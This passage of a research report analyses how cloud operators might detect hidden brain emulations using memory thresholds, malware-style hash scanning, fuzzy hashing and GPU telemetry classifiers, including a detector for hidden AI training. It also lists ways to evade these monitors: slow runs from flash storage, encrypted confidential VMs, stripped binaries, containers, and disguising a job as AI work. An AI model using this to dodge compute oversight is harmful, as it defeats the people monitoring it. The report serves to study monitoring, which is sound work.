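A customer who doesn't mind waiting can use fewer processors. The memory requirement stays the same, because any neuron might fire at the next step and the program will then need its synapses. The number of machines a job needs is roughly the larger of these two quantities:

total memory ÷ memory per machine

work per simulated second ÷ (work each machine does per second × real-time factor)

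Doubling the real-time factor halves the processing speed an emulation needs but doesn't change how much memory it needs. CerebroSim kept 94 percent of its efficiency when Feng and colleagues scaled it from 4,608 nodes to 18,432, so it ran about 3.8 times as fast on four times the hardware. Someone trying to avoid notice could instead use 4,608 nodes and accept a run about 3.8 times as long. The model doesn't fit in memory on fewer nodes than that, so a longer run can't reduce the node count further.

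Some simulations run fastest on close to the minimum number of chips that can hold them. Schöfmann and colleagues needed four Graphcore chips to hold the cortical benchmark, which ran at 22.7 times real time. On eight chips, it reached at most 15.6 times real time.

An operator should therefore set the threshold by memory, not processor use. A slow emulation also makes the user wait. At a thousandth of the brain's speed, one day of simulated life takes almost three years.

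### Stored and regenerated connections

Feng and colleagues found two ways to reduce CerebroSim's memory, and tested them on 144 nodes simulating 0.78 percent of the brain.

They began with the index that the program uses to find the synapses for each arriving spike. In a common design, every process keeps an entry for every neuron in the brain, even though most have no targets on that process. Removing the empty entries cut memory use to 65.0 percent of the baseline. In some programs, the index can take more memory than the synapses. Li calculates that, without a redesign, the index in his simulator would take about 5.5 TB per server at 86 billion neurons, more than nine times as much as the synapse data.

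Next, they stopped storing the synapses and regenerated them each time a neuron fired, using a seed computed from the neuron's number and other identifiers. This cut memory use to 21.8 percent of the baseline and barely changed the running time. CerebroSim's synapses never change, so the program had no learned changes to store.

A measured connectome has no such seed, so an emulation would have to store its wiring. This inference cannot be tested yet because no human connectome exists, but information theory supports it.

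To estimate the minimum storage for arbitrary wiring, suppose each of N neurons connects to k others, and any set of k targets is equally likely. Recording the targets then takes about log₂(eN/k) bits per synapse, where e is approximately 2.718. For 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, k is about 1,160, so each synapse takes 27.6 bits, or roughly 3.5 bytes. The whole brain takes about 345 TB before adding any strengths or delays. A 64-bit seed can select at most 2⁶⁴ different wirings, while the number of possible ones is about 2 raised to the power of 2.8 × 10¹⁵, so the chance that some seed produces one particular person's brain is effectively zero.

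This figure isn't a strict minimum, because real wiring isn't uniformly random. Nearby neurons are more likely to connect, for example, and a program could use such regularities to shorten the description. It could also generate a typical brain from rules and store only how a particular person's brain differs from it. Nobody knows how much storage that would save, but the program can't leave out the differences, since they are presumably what make it an emulation of that person.

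A customer who simulates a measured connectome also has to upload it to the cloud. NEST GPU currently builds its networks from rules at the start of each run, and Golosio and colleagues list efficient loading of complete connectomes from files as future work. Uploading 2 PB over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take about 44 hours, and the provider could see the traffic even if the customer had encrypted the data.

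### What would lower the threshold

Compression is the simplest option. Storing each synapse in 5 bytes instead of 20 cuts the memory requirement to a quarter, and based on the estimate above, lossless compression might reduce it somewhat further. The program would then spend time unpacking synapses at every spike.

A coarser model could save more. Merging the fly's 54.5 million contacts into 15.1 million connections reduced the count 3.6-fold. This may lose very little in a model that treats each neuron as a point, but it would discard information in a model of branching neurons, where the position of each contact matters. In the Digital Brain, neurons in the cortex and subcortical regions have an average of 1,000 inputs each, and those in the brainstem and cerebellum have only 100. This kept the total number of inputs below 50 trillion, less than a third of the estimate for the neocortex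 alone. Since nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, a monitor can't be sure where to put the threshold.

Cheaper storage is a bigger problem for the screen. A simulator could keep its synapses on flash drives instead of in main memory, and read a neuron's synapses only when the neuron fires. Suppose a drive holds 30 TB and reads 10 GB per second. Storing 2 PB would take 67 drives, which fit in a few servers. If neurons fire once per second on average, the program has to read every synapse about once per simulated second, and reading a full drive takes 3,000 seconds. The emulation would run at least 3,000 times slower than the brain, so a simulated day would take more than eight years. Main memory would still have to hold the neurons and the spikes in transit, but these need terabytes rather than petabytes.

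This rough calculation describes an untested design and ignores learning, which would wear out the drives by constantly rewriting them. Still, a customer with a human connectome could escape a screen based on main memory by running the emulation extremely slowly. To catch that, an operator would have to count stored data too, but many ordinary customers keep petabytes of video, backups or scientific measurements.

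Main memory is also growing. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator, which had 10 TB in 2004, with the US supercomputer El Capitan, which has more than 5.4 PB. This is a 540-fold increase in two decades, or a doubling about every 2.2 years. El Capitan could already hold the 2 PB model in its fast memory. As large machines become common, a threshold that flags a handful of customers today will flag many more.

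### What stands out in a cloud today

A fly emulation would be invisible. It needs less memory than many ordinary desktop programs, and Li's version runs in a browser tab.

Screening by size would probably miss a mouse emulation too. At 20 bytes per synapse, the emulation needs 1.4 to 14 TB of memory, or 18 to 175 Nvidia H100 GPUs with 80 GB each. AI companies run jobs of this size all the time, since a language model with a trillion parameters needs 2 TB to run at two bytes per parameter and several times that to train. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that a mouse emulation would need only a fairly small GPU cluster, even with five compartments per neuron. Size screening therefore does little to protect emulated animals, which Chomanski worried would be least able to complain.

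A human emulation held in main memory would be among the largest jobs in any cloud. The smallest figure in the first table, 0.5 PB, would fill the memory of 6,250 H100s. At 20 bytes per synapse, 100 trillion synapses would fill 25,000 H100s and a quadrillion would fill 250,000. Zanichelli and colleagues describe xAI's Colossus cluster as having 100,000 H100s, with plans to roughly double it. A human emulation would need between a sixteenth and two and a half times those 100,000. Only a few organizations can rent or build on this scale, so the job would be hard to overlook and an operator could check each organization individually. Nearly all of them use this much hardware for AI, however, so a human emulation could still pass for a large AI job.

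## Looking for simulator software, as clouds look for hidden mining

When a workload's size isn't enough to tell whether it is brain emulation, a more direct approach is to look for brain simulation software. Cloud companies already search their machines for hidden cryptocurrency miners, and some of the same tools could search for brain simulators. But these tools work partly because of features of mining that brain emulation doesn't share.

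### How hidden mining works

Many cryptocurrencies pay people to solve puzzles by brute force. A miner's computer repeatedly runs a fixed algorithm on slightly different inputs until it finds an output that the currency's network will accept, a procedure called proof of work. Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, point out that mining rarely covers its electricity costs without specialized hardware. But it can be very profitable for cryptojackers, who use other people's computers and leave them to pay the bill.

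*CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attack usually proceeds. The attacker combines a mining program, such as the open-source XMRig, with a harmless application and gets it onto a cloud machine, for example by using leaked credentials. The program connects to a mining pool, a service that shares out work among many miners. It then repeatedly fetches a task, computes, and sends back any valid result. Some mining programs also restore themselves after somebody deletes them, and 40 of the 123 samples that Park and colleagues ran used the Linux job scheduler to do this. One mining program, WatchDog, operated undetected for two years.

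### Google's scanner

Google Cloud's VM Threat Detection searches customers' virtual machines for cryptocurrency miners. It scans each machine as soon as the customer creates it and every 30 minutes after that. It reads the machine's memory from the hypervisor, without pausing the machine or installing anything inside it, so malware that has taken over the operating system has little opportunity to interfere.

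The service collects the names of running applications, the processor use of each process, hardware counter readings and information about the machine code that the processor has executed. It also hashes memory pages, which are small blocks of memory, typically four kilobytes each. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a page's contents. Identical pages have the same hash, but changing a single byte produces a completely different one. The service compares the hashes with those of known mining programs, so this step only works on code that Google has already examined.

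Another module searches for patterns instead of exact copies. Google's example is proof-of-work constants, which are numbers built into a mining algorithm. Rewriting a miner from scratch changes all its page hashes, but the new program must still use the same constants, or the network would reject its results.

When either module finds a match, the service tries to identify the responsible process and reports it to the customer. Google Cloud lists no other way to trigger a mining alert, so it's unclear how much the counter readings contribute. The documentation gives no detection rate or false-positive rate.

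The service can't scan Confidential VMs, Google's version of confidential computing, because they encrypt memory as it moves in and out of the processor. It also doesn't support machines with Arm processors, and it scans memory only in Google's cloud. A separate daily scan checks copies of customers' disks for known malware, but it skips disks that customers have encrypted with their own keys.

Encryption would leave a serious gap in any search for emulations. The encrypted simulation that Sandberg recommended would hide lawful emulations from the scanner, but a thief could also use it to hide a stolen copy.

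The service also depends on the customer's cooperation, since customers can switch it off. That is reasonable for cryptojacking, where the customer is usually the victim and wants to find the miner. In a search for secret emulations, the customer would be the suspect, so Google would have to scan the memory of customers' machines whether or not they agreed. If a government ordered the scans, they might conflict with the limits on unreasonable searches that Lu describes.

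### Research detectors and their test data

Researchers have published much more than Google has about how well their detectors work. Gangwal and colleagues used hardware performance counters to record 28 types of event, such as cache misses and mispredicted branches, ten times a second on two laptops. They ran 11 mining algorithms and 11 other demanding tasks, including video games, 3D rendering and a molecular dynamics simulation, and took 50 samples of each. Their best classifier distinguished mining from the other tasks with 100 percent accuracy on one laptop and 99.9 percent on the other, and five-second samples were enough.

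Two other tests are more informative about brain simulators. When Gangwal and colleagues trained the classifier on one Bitcoin-mining program and tested it on another, it still scored at least 99.7 percent, because both programs have to run the same algorithm. But a classifier trained on one type of processor did not work on another, so an operator would need new training data for every processor model in its cloud.

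CryptoGuard instead monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or give up its turn on the processor. Recording every call from every process would add too much overhead, so CryptoGuard works in two phases. It first keeps a compact table of approximate call counts for each machine and uses a neural network to check whether the mix looks suspicious. If it does, CryptoGuard examines individual processes on that machine, using the sequence of calls from the last 30 to 90 seconds.

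Park and colleagues report average F1 scores of 96.12 percent for the first phase and 92.26 percent for the second. (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and is high only if both are.) The averages cover two neural network designs, which scored 96.67 and 87.86 percent in the second phase. CryptoGuard's F1 stayed near 98 percent even when miners were deliberately slowed to use only an eighth of the processor, while the F1 of a rival method based on processor use fell to 33 percent.

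The test was easier than detecting mining in a real cloud would be. Of the 123 mining samples, 100 belonged to a single family, and the harmless programs were five common kinds of server software, none of them scientific computing. In the first phase, the training data came from the first 168 seconds of the recordings and the test data from the last 90, so the classifier was tested on programs it had been trained on. CryptoGuard also relies on an agent running inside the customer's system, which somebody hiding an emulation could remove.

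A later evaluation shows how much the choice of test data matters. Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, wanted to compare six standard machine-learning methods but found no public dataset of mining recorded in a real cloud. Park and colleagues did release their data, but it came from 50 virtual machines in a laboratory. Chakravorty and Elsayed therefore used two stand-in datasets, one of traffic between smart devices and the other of older records of network attacks.

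On the smart-device data, one method appeared to be 99.996 percent accurate, but the attacks had taken place in consecutive blocks of time, so it could identify most of them from the timestamp. Without the timestamps and other identifying information, five of the six methods still caught about 97 percent of attacks, but around 57 percent of their flags were false alarms. On the network data, accuracy was above 99.5 percent when the test set contained only familiar types of attack, but fell to between 77 and 80 percent on the official test set, which includes new types.

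A detector for brain emulations would be harder to validate than one for mining, because researchers can run real miners, while human emulations are still hypothetical. Laboratory tests on simulators could produce results that look as impressive as the 99.996 percent but are misleading for similar reasons.

### What six simulators leave behind

Applying Google's method to brain simulation would require a list of programs to look for. Plausible candidates are NEST, NEST GPU and Arbor, which earlier sections introduced, and NEURON, Brian 2 and GeNN. NEURON simulates neurons as branching structures, Brian 2 lets users write a model's equations in Python, and GeNN generates simulation code for GPUs.

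Fixed hashes work best on NEST. According to *Efficient parameter calibration and real-time simulation of large-scale spiking neural networks* (2023), NEST can use precompiled models, which users control through a Python interface called PyNEST. People who install the same packaged release should therefore have the same machine code in memory. Those who need a new type of neuron can describe it in a language called NESTML. The software presented in *NESTML* (Linssen, Babu and colleagues, 2025) translates that description into C++ and compiles it for NEST, which adds code whose hash would not be on any fixed list.

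NEURON users do this routinely. They describe ion channels and synapses in text files called MOD files. According to NEURON's *Mechanism building with CMake*, the build tools translate these files into C++ and produce a library named nrnmech and an executable named "special". *Building MOD Files*, from the documentation of Neurodamus, a tool for running NEURON models, gives the library's file name as libnrnmech.so. The names are the same for every user but the contents depend on the model, so a search by name would find files that a search by hash missed. SONATA extension's *MOD Files and Mechanisms* lists components built into NEURON, which also have fixed names, such as ExpSyn and IntFire1. Arbor can also compile components written in a version of NMODL, the language of MOD files.

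Brian 2 generates code for almost every model. Brian's *Computational methods and efficiency* describes two main ways to run that code. In the default mode, Python runs the simulation loop and calls modules that Brian has compiled for the model and saved on disk. In standalone mode, Brian writes a complete C++ program. By default, Brian compiles for the type of processor it is running on, so two people simulating the same model may get different machine code. But every standalone program calls functions named brian_start and brian_end, so a text search for those names could find programs that a hash search would miss, as long as the names remain in the compiled file.

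| Simulator | What a scan could look for | New code for each model? |
|---|---|---|
| NEST | Precompiled models; the PyNEST interface | Only for custom models, through NESTML |
| NEURON | "special" and libnrnmech.so; names of built-in components | For custom components, which are common |
| Arbor | Its compiled library | For custom components |
| Brian 2 | The Brian package and its saved modules; brian_start and brian_end | Yes, except in a Python-only fallback mode |
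| GeNN | Features common to its generated code | Yes |
| NEST GPU | Its compiled GPU library | Apparently not yet; NESTML support was in development in mid-2025 |

A list of fixed hashes would therefore miss the model code of nearly all Brian 2 and GeNN users, even though they have nothing to hide. It would do better with NEST and NEURON, because Google's scanner hashes individual pages. If a NEURON user adds a custom ion channel, the pages holding the rest of the simulator can still match. This is an inference from how the programs and the scanner work, and nobody appears to have tested it. It also assumes that the user installed a standard copy, but many researchers compile their own, and a different compiler or setting changes the machine code throughout.

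### Matching programs that are similar but not identical

Supercomputer operators have the same problem with all kinds of scientific software. They want to know what people run, partly because some users have been caught mining cryptocurrency on research machines. Peisert (2010) warned in *Fingerprinting Communication and Computation on HPC Machines* that users can rename their programs and that the libraries a program loads provide only limited information.

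More recent work borrows fuzzy hashing from malware detection. An ordinary hash changes completely when the file changes slightly. A fuzzy hash divides the file into chunks at points determined by the content, hashes each chunk and joins the results. A small edit then changes only part of the hash, and the similarity of two hashes can be scored from 0 to 100. *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (Jakobsche and Ciorba, 2024) gives the example of two versions of a malaria simulator, built with different compilers, whose function names had fuzzy hashes with a similarity of 79.

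Jakobsche and Ciorba collected 5,333 executable files from 92 scientific applications on a Swiss university cluster. They made fuzzy hashes of each file's raw contents, readable text and list of function names, and trained a classifier on the hashes. It achieved an average F1 of 90 percent across applications. Function names were the most useful, accounting for 79 percent of the classifier's feature importance, compared with 7 percent for the raw contents. This is encouraging for detecting Brian 2, whose standalone programs share function names even though the rest of their code varies.

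They also withheld 19 applications from training to test whether the classifier would label them as unknown. It did so for 75 percent of their files and misclassified the rest as applications it had been trained on, so an operator using it to find unusual software would have missed a quarter of those files.

*SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) applied the method on LUMI, a large supercomputer in Finland. SIREN loads a small library into each program as it starts, and records the program's other libraries, its compilers and several fuzzy hashes. Twelve volunteers ran 13,448 jobs with it over three months. One volunteer used 175 different executables of the climate model ICON, so a list of exact hashes would have needed 175 entries to cover them.

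The data also included a program with an uninformative name, which matched a known copy of ICON perfectly on all six fuzzy hashes that Jakobsche and colleagues compared. Some other copies of ICON had a similarity of 0 to this program when compared as whole files, but 82 when compared by function names. The program also loaded a library for climate simulations, which supported the match.

Neither study included a neural simulator. The closest is FSL, a package for analyzing brain scans, which the 2024 classifier identified almost perfectly. The method would probably work on ordinary installations of NEST or NEURON, since their function names and libraries are distinctive. Simulations controlled from Python are harder to identify because the running program is then Python, and the 2024 classifier couldn't tell such programs apart. SIREN can distinguish them by checking which compiled packages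 Python has loaded, so it would probably detect PyNEST or Brian.

Ordinary choices can defeat either method. People often remove the list of function names from a finished program to save space, which also removes the 2024 classifier's best evidence. SIREN can't collect data from programs inside containers, which bundle software with everything it needs, or from programs with all their libraries built in. It also ran only when users chose to load it.

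### How far the comparison with mining holds

Mining is unusually easy to recognize because every miner of a currency has to run the same algorithm exactly. Gangwal and colleagues needed only 11 algorithms to cover nearly all the currencies mined by the ten largest pools. But anybody can write a new brain simulator, and its results don't have to match another program's digit for digit to be useful.

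An emulation also has no equivalent of proof-of-work constants. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron's update multiplies by a fixed number, but that number depends on the time step and the neuron's time constant. It is about 0.990 in the cortical benchmark, and doubling the time constant changes it to 0.995. A more detailed neuron model uses different equations.

A search for a fixed list of programs can easily miss the largest simulations. CerebroSim, which simulated 86 billion neurons, and Li's simulator, which ran a mouse-sized network on 30 servers, are not among the six simulators in the table. Their developers wrote new software to fit larger networks into memory or run them faster, not to avoid detection, and anyone attempting a human emulation would probably do the same. An operator could add both programs to the list now, but the next record simulation might use something else. A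 software search is therefore most likely to find small simulations by people using standard tools, who give a monitor the least reason to worry.

Miners also have to keep contacting a pool, because they earn nothing until they submit their results. Defenders can look for this traffic, but it is getting harder to spot. Park and colleagues note that attackers now use private pools, unusual ports and encrypted connections, which often defeat lists of known addresses. A brain emulation needs no outside service, so once the customer has uploaded the connectome, it could run for months without sending anything out of the building. An emulated person who talked to people outside would produce traffic, but it could look like any other conversation or video call.

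A match also means something different for simulators than for miners. If a scanner finds XMRig on a company's web server, the company can say at once whether it installed the program, and usually it did not. NEST on a university's machines is almost certainly running a neuroscientist's ordinary simulation. The same copy of NEST can run a randomly wired network or one based on a real connectome, so finding it shows at most that somebody is simulating neurons. That could help an operator decide which jobs to ask about, but it would be a poor basis for an accusation.

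Hashes might be more useful for finding stolen data than for finding simulators. The lawful owner of an emulation could divide its synapse data into blocks, hash each one and give the hashes to cloud companies. The companies could then search for matching blocks without receiving the data, and a match would identify whose brain it was, whatever simulator the thief used. This idea is extrapolated from malware scanning, and nobody seems to have tested it. It would work only on unencrypted copies in the original format, and blocks would stop matching once learning changed the synapse data in them. It also wouldn't help a person whose brain someone had secretly scanned and emulated, because no lawful owner would have hashes to register.

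## Classifying jobs from chip counters and network traffic

An operator may be able to recognize a program by its behavior even when its code is unfamiliar. Rewriting a simulator changes its hashes and function names, but the new version still has to update neurons and deliver spikes, which may leave similar traces in chip counters and network traffic. Researchers have trained classifiers on such traces to identify scientific programs on supercomputers and, more recently, AI training on GPUs. None of the tests below is reported to have included a brain simulator, so how well the approach would work on one can only be inferred.

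### Identifying supercomputer programs by their messages

Whalen, Peisert and Bishop (2012), in *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations*, tried to identify the programs that produced a set of message logs from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They were partly worried about misuse, since websites were already selling password cracking on rented machines.

Their data came from MPI, a standard that many supercomputer programs use to pass messages between processes. A logging library recorded each MPI call's type, sending process, receiving process, number of bytes, and how many times the program repeated it. These features differ between programs because the programs do different mathematics. A program that solves equations on a grid, for example, mostly exchanges data between neighboring parts of the grid.

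The team collected 1,681 logs from 29 programs and trained three kinds of classifier. They scored each one by F1, the measure that Park and colleagues used for CryptoGuard. It is calculated from precision P (the share of flags that are correct) and recall R (the detection rate):

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

In the earlier invented example, the operator flagged 28 jobs and caught 18 of the 20 brain simulations, so P is 64 percent, R is 90 percent and F1 is 75 percent.

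The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its average F1 over the 29 programs was 88.3 percent. A Bayesian network that allowed for links between the features scored 88.1 percent, but a simpler version that treated them as independent scored only 80.7 percent, so the combination of features matters. For instance, in a program that simulates general relativity, the messages that repeated most often were also very small.

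When the classifiers made mistakes, they usually confused programs that do the same kind of mathematics or share a library. They did fairly well on some programs that resemble brain simulators. The random forest scored 94 percent on Graph500, which searches large graphs, and 80 to 86 percent on three programs for sparse linear algebra (calculations on tables that are mostly zeros).

These scores are for single calls, not whole jobs. An operator might do better by combining the classifier's answers for all of a job's calls. However, the team appears to have split individual calls, rather than whole runs, between the training and test data, so the classifier may have trained on other calls from the runs it was tested on. The logging library also recorded calls from inside each program, whereas a cloud operator watching the network would see packets between machines but not the type of call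 that produced them.

Whalen, Engle and colleagues (2012), in *Network-Theoretic Classification of Parallel Computation Patterns*, compared whole runs. For each process, they calculated the share of its calls that were of each type, and tested whether two runs differed by more than chance would explain. If enough processes matched (half of them worked well as a cutoff), they concluded that the runs came from the same program. The method correctly matched 92.3 percent of runs of the same program and wrongly matched 0.5 percent of runs of different ones.

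A stricter method, which required the same pattern of senders and receivers, matched only 26.6 percent of runs of the same program, because a program's traffic can change with its input. The molecular dynamics program NAMD, for example, communicated differently when it simulated different arrangements of molecules. Spike traffic changes even within a run, so the strict method would probably fail on brain simulations. Counting types of call should work better, but NEST GPU can use either direct messages or collective operations, so two runs of the same simulator could have completely different mixes of calls.

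### Detecting AI training from nine GPU readings

The most thorough recent test, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), addressed the narrower question of whether a GPU is training an AI model. It used nine GPU readings, taken once a second through Nvidia's standard monitoring interface: processor utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, power draw, temperature, processor and memory clock speeds, and the data flowing each way between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Taking these readings doesn't measurably slow the job. Nvidia's detailed profiler can read many more counters, but the paper cites a study in which it increased running times by 1,200 to 5,300 percent.

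The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200 data center chip. Of these, 867 were AI training, 352 were inference (using a finished AI model) and 185 were something else. They cut the recordings into short windows, calculated 166 features for each window, and trained a random forest of 400 trees on those features.

With 30-second windows, the classifier was 98.2 percent accurate, detecting 98.9 percent of training with a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent. These figures cover nearly all the runs, apparently including 421 in which Rahman and Tajdari had disguised the training. On undisguised work alone, the classifier made no mistakes on new runs of workloads it had been trained on. When Rahman and Tajdari left each workload out of the training data in turn and tested the classifier on it, accuracy averaged 97.6 percent.

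The classifier worked well on new GPU models as long as its training data covered a variety of GPUs. When all the data from one GPU model was left out of training, the classifier was still at least 99.4 percent accurate on that model. But classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU were often less than 50 percent accurate on data-center GPUs.

To separate AI from other work, the version of the classifier intended for deployment relies heavily on levels, such as peak memory use, power draw and how busy the chip stays. To separate training from inference, it uses changes in the readings over time instead of their absolute levels. One such feature is autocorrelation, which measures how closely a signal resembles itself a few seconds earlier and so picks up repeated cycles. Training and inference produce different patterns because training follows each forward pass through the model with a backward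 pass to calculate how to change the model. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training takes roughly three times as much as inference for the same amount of text.

A single measure would not have been enough to classify the jobs. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations without training, and in 101 of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic (arithmetic intensity) fell within the range for training. Low arithmetic intensity alone may therefore not reliably identify brain simulations.

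The study's catalogue lists no spiking simulation. The non-AI runs consisted of 65 runs of scientific computing (including Fourier transforms and simulations of particles that attract one another), 36 of cryptocurrency mining, 36 of rendering or video processing, 34 of idle GPUs and 14 described only as miscellaneous. If someone ran NEST GPU on a monitored chip, the classifier's correct output would be "not training", which would not help an operator find an emulation. To detect one, the operator would need to add a category for brain simulation and retrain the classifier.

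Readings once a second may also be too slow for this, because they can't resolve a cycle shorter than two seconds. If the shortest delay between neurons is 1.5 milliseconds, a simulation would have to run more than 1,300 times slower than the brain for its exchange cycle to last that long. Slower rhythms in the simulated brain are more promising. The slow waves of deep sleep come roughly once a second, so in a simulation running 15 times slower than the brain, the load on the chip might rise and fall about every 15 seconds. This is a guess based on how simulators work, and no published measurement confirms it.

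### What happens with unfamiliar programs

A cloud will always contain programs that a classifier wasn't trained on, and many classifiers can't label a program as unknown. In *CWD*, Hossain, Mebratu and colleagues (2022) at Intel recorded 72 hardware and software counters while running six common cloud workloads. Their classifier identified the workloads with 93 percent accuracy when all six were in the training data. They then trained it on four and tested it on the other two. It labeled a program for Bayesian inference, a statistical method, as AI every time. The researchers suspect this was because both programs used a Python-based framework. It labeled the database MongoDB as WordPress 67 percent of the time and as MySQL, another database, the other 33 percent.

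The study included only ten runs of each workload on one type of server, but similar mistakes could happen with brain simulations. A classifier trained without any would label one as whichever known program it most resembled, and a classifier trained only on NEST might do the same with Arbor.

One remedy is to train the classifier only on examples of the target workload and reject everything that looks different. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* tests such a "one-class" method, using power readings from a single GPU to verify language-model training. For brain simulations, this would avoid the need to collect examples of every other cloud workload. But if the training examples all came from one or two simulators, the classifier would reject brain simulations run on any other simulator.

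Work on GPU power management illustrates how coarse measurements can mislead. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) grouped 18 workloads by power draw and by how heavily they used the GPU's arithmetic units and memory. Unrelated programs often ended up together. The molecular dynamics program LAMMPS was in the same compute-heavy group as inference with a Llama language model. For Qwen1.5-MoE, a language model added later, the closest match in power draw was MILC, which simulates quarks.

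Related programs also ended up in different groups. Jain and colleagues ran two versions of PageRank, an algorithm that ranks the points in a network by their connections. On the same data, one version was limited by arithmetic and the other by memory. Changing the input size moved MILC from one group to another. Their method was designed to predict how programs respond to lower clock speeds, not to identify them, so a classifier with more features could probably separate some of these cases. But two simulators of the same brain could easily differ as much as the two versions of PageRank.

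### Programs that behave like brain simulators

A fair test would include the programs that a detector is most likely to mistake for brain emulation. Distinguishing NEST from a web server or a video encoder would be too easy.

*Application-Driven Exascale* (Herten, Achilles and colleagues, 2024) is a good source of harder cases. It presents a suite of 23 benchmark programs assembled to help choose the design of JUPITER, a European supercomputer. The suite includes Arbor, Graph500 and several kinds of physical simulation, and most of the programs are free to download. *An HPC Benchmark Survey and Taxonomy for Characterization* (2025) lists many more benchmarks and tags them by behavior. For example, it tags the HPC Challenge suite for irregular memory access and a large memory footprint, which are also traits of a large brain simulation.

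The last column of this table is inferred from how the programs work.

| Look-alike | Examples | What it shares with brain simulation | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph analytics | Graph500, PageRank | Scattered reads from a large table of connections | A search finishes and starts again; there is no simulated clock |
| Sparse linear algebra | HPCG, SuperLU | Repeated reads from a large, mostly empty table | Many solvers read the same entries in the same order on each pass |
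| Particle simulation | GROMACS, NAMD, PIConGPU | Short time steps with regular exchanges | Most interactions are local, so much of the traffic goes to a few neighbors |
| Agent-based and tissue simulation | NAStJA | Repeated steps and irregular memory reads | Cells affect only nearby cells |
| Spiking networks for machine learning | Image classifiers | Similar neuron equations | Batches of short, separate inputs |
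| Other brain research software | The Virtual Brain | The same users and often the same machines | Models whole brain regions, so it needs little memory |

NAStJA may be the hardest of these to classify on ordinary processors. In the JUPITER benchmark it simulates about 600,000 biological cells sorting themselves into tissue, and it reads memory so irregularly that its developers consider it unsuitable for GPUs. Herten and colleagues' 2019 tests included The Virtual Brain alongside NEST and Arbor, because neuroscientists use all three. If The Virtual Brain were missing from the training data, a classifier might learn to recognize a neuroscience laboratory's habits instead of spiking simulation.

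### The missing experiment

Testing whether a classifier can distinguish brain simulations from these look-alikes would take a modest amount of computing time. Researchers could run six simulators (NEST, NEST GPU, GeNN, Brian 2, NEURON and Arbor) on three networks and three types of hardware, ten times per combination. That would be at most 540 runs, since some simulators don't support all the hardware. An equal number of look-alike runs would bring the total to 1,080. Rahman and Tajdari's runs averaged about five minutes of GPU time. At a similar average, the full test would take about 90 hours on single machines. Tests on clusters would take more computing time.

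The cortical benchmark is an obvious choice for one network because many simulators already support it. Senk and colleagues list runs of it with NEST GPU on four different Nvidia chips, two for data centers and two for gaming. The second could be the fly connectome, since it maps the wiring of a real brain. The third could be a random network that researchers can scale to fill a chosen amount of memory.

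Size matters because a small network may leave a large chip mostly idle. In *Spark* (2026), the GPU version of Brian 2 was slower than every version that ran on an ordinary processor. One suggested reason was that groups of about 10,000 neurons were too small to benefit from the GPU. The look-alikes should also use similar amounts of memory and numbers of machines, or the classifier could succeed by measuring size. JUPITER's designers prepared versions of some benchmarks that fill 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of a GPU's memory, and the same approach would work here.

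The JUPITER version of Arbor would need changing before anyone used it as an example of brain activity. It arranges neurons in rings, with a single spike traveling around each, to make the results predictable and easy to check. Its developers also made the connections sparse to emphasize arithmetic. The program spent 52 percent of its time on ion channels and 33 percent on the equation for voltage along a neuron's branches, and all of its communication took place during this computation. A more realistic network might put a different load on the machine.

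The most important part of the experiment would be holding whole simulators out of the training data. Researchers would train the classifier on five simulators and test it on the sixth, then repeat this for each one. If they left out only individual runs, the classifier could learn to recognize NEST without learning anything about brain simulation in general. Rahman and Tajdari's 97.6 percent comes from a tougher test than leaving out individual runs, but for most of the workloads they left out, the training data still included a similar one, such as another language model.

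Some simulators share code, which complicates holding one out for testing. Brian2GeNN, which Li used for comparison, runs Brian models through GeNN, so if GeNN is the simulator under test, the researchers must remove Brian2GeNN from the training data too. They should hold out whole look-alike programs in the same way, since a detector in a real cloud would constantly encounter programs that weren't in its training data.

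There is no agreed standard for success. A reasonable one would require the detector to catch at least 90 percent of jobs from every held-out simulator while flagging at most 1 percent of held-out look-alikes, with the threshold fixed before the test. The 90 percent should apply to each simulator rather than to their average, because someone hiding an emulation could choose the simulator the detector handles worst. The detector should also do clearly better than a simple rule based on memory and the number of machines.

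Showing that the false-positive rate is below 1 percent requires testing many look-alike jobs. If the detector flagged none of 300 independent look-alikes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Repeated runs of Graph500 on the same graph aren't independent, so the researchers would need many different programs and inputs. A detector that caught NEST, GeNN and Brian 2 but missed Arbor and NEURON would still be worth reporting as a detector for simulations of simple neurons.

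Another test would be to run the fly connectome's real wiring and a shuffled copy in the same simulator. Researchers could keep each neuron's number of connections the same and adjust the shuffled network until it fired at a similar rate. If the hardware load doesn't depend on where the wiring came from, a classifier should do no better than chance at telling which one was running.

### Emulations built like AI models

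When customers aren't trying to hide anything, the hardest emulation to identify is one written with the same tools as an AI model. It may run the same routines on the same GPUs as thousands of AI jobs.

Tools for this already exist. *BrainFuse* (2026) combines AI methods with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, a detailed neuron model that describes the flow of ions through the cell membrane. Its developers used it to model a circuit that controls movement in *C. elegans* and to reproduce an existing simulation of the cortex. *A differentiable brain simulator bridging brain simulation and brain-inspired computing* (2023) presents a "differentiable" simulator, meaning that a program can calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect the result. AI training depends on the same calculation.

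Such an emulation might resemble AI training at one time and AI inference at another. While researchers adjusted its parameters to match recordings from a brain, the program would make forward and backward passes, and a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's could reasonably classify this as training. Once they finished and ran the emulation, the backward passes would stop. Network traffic might not distinguish emulation from AI training either, because GeNN can already train spiking networks across several GPUs using NCCL, an Nvidia communication library that AI training also uses.

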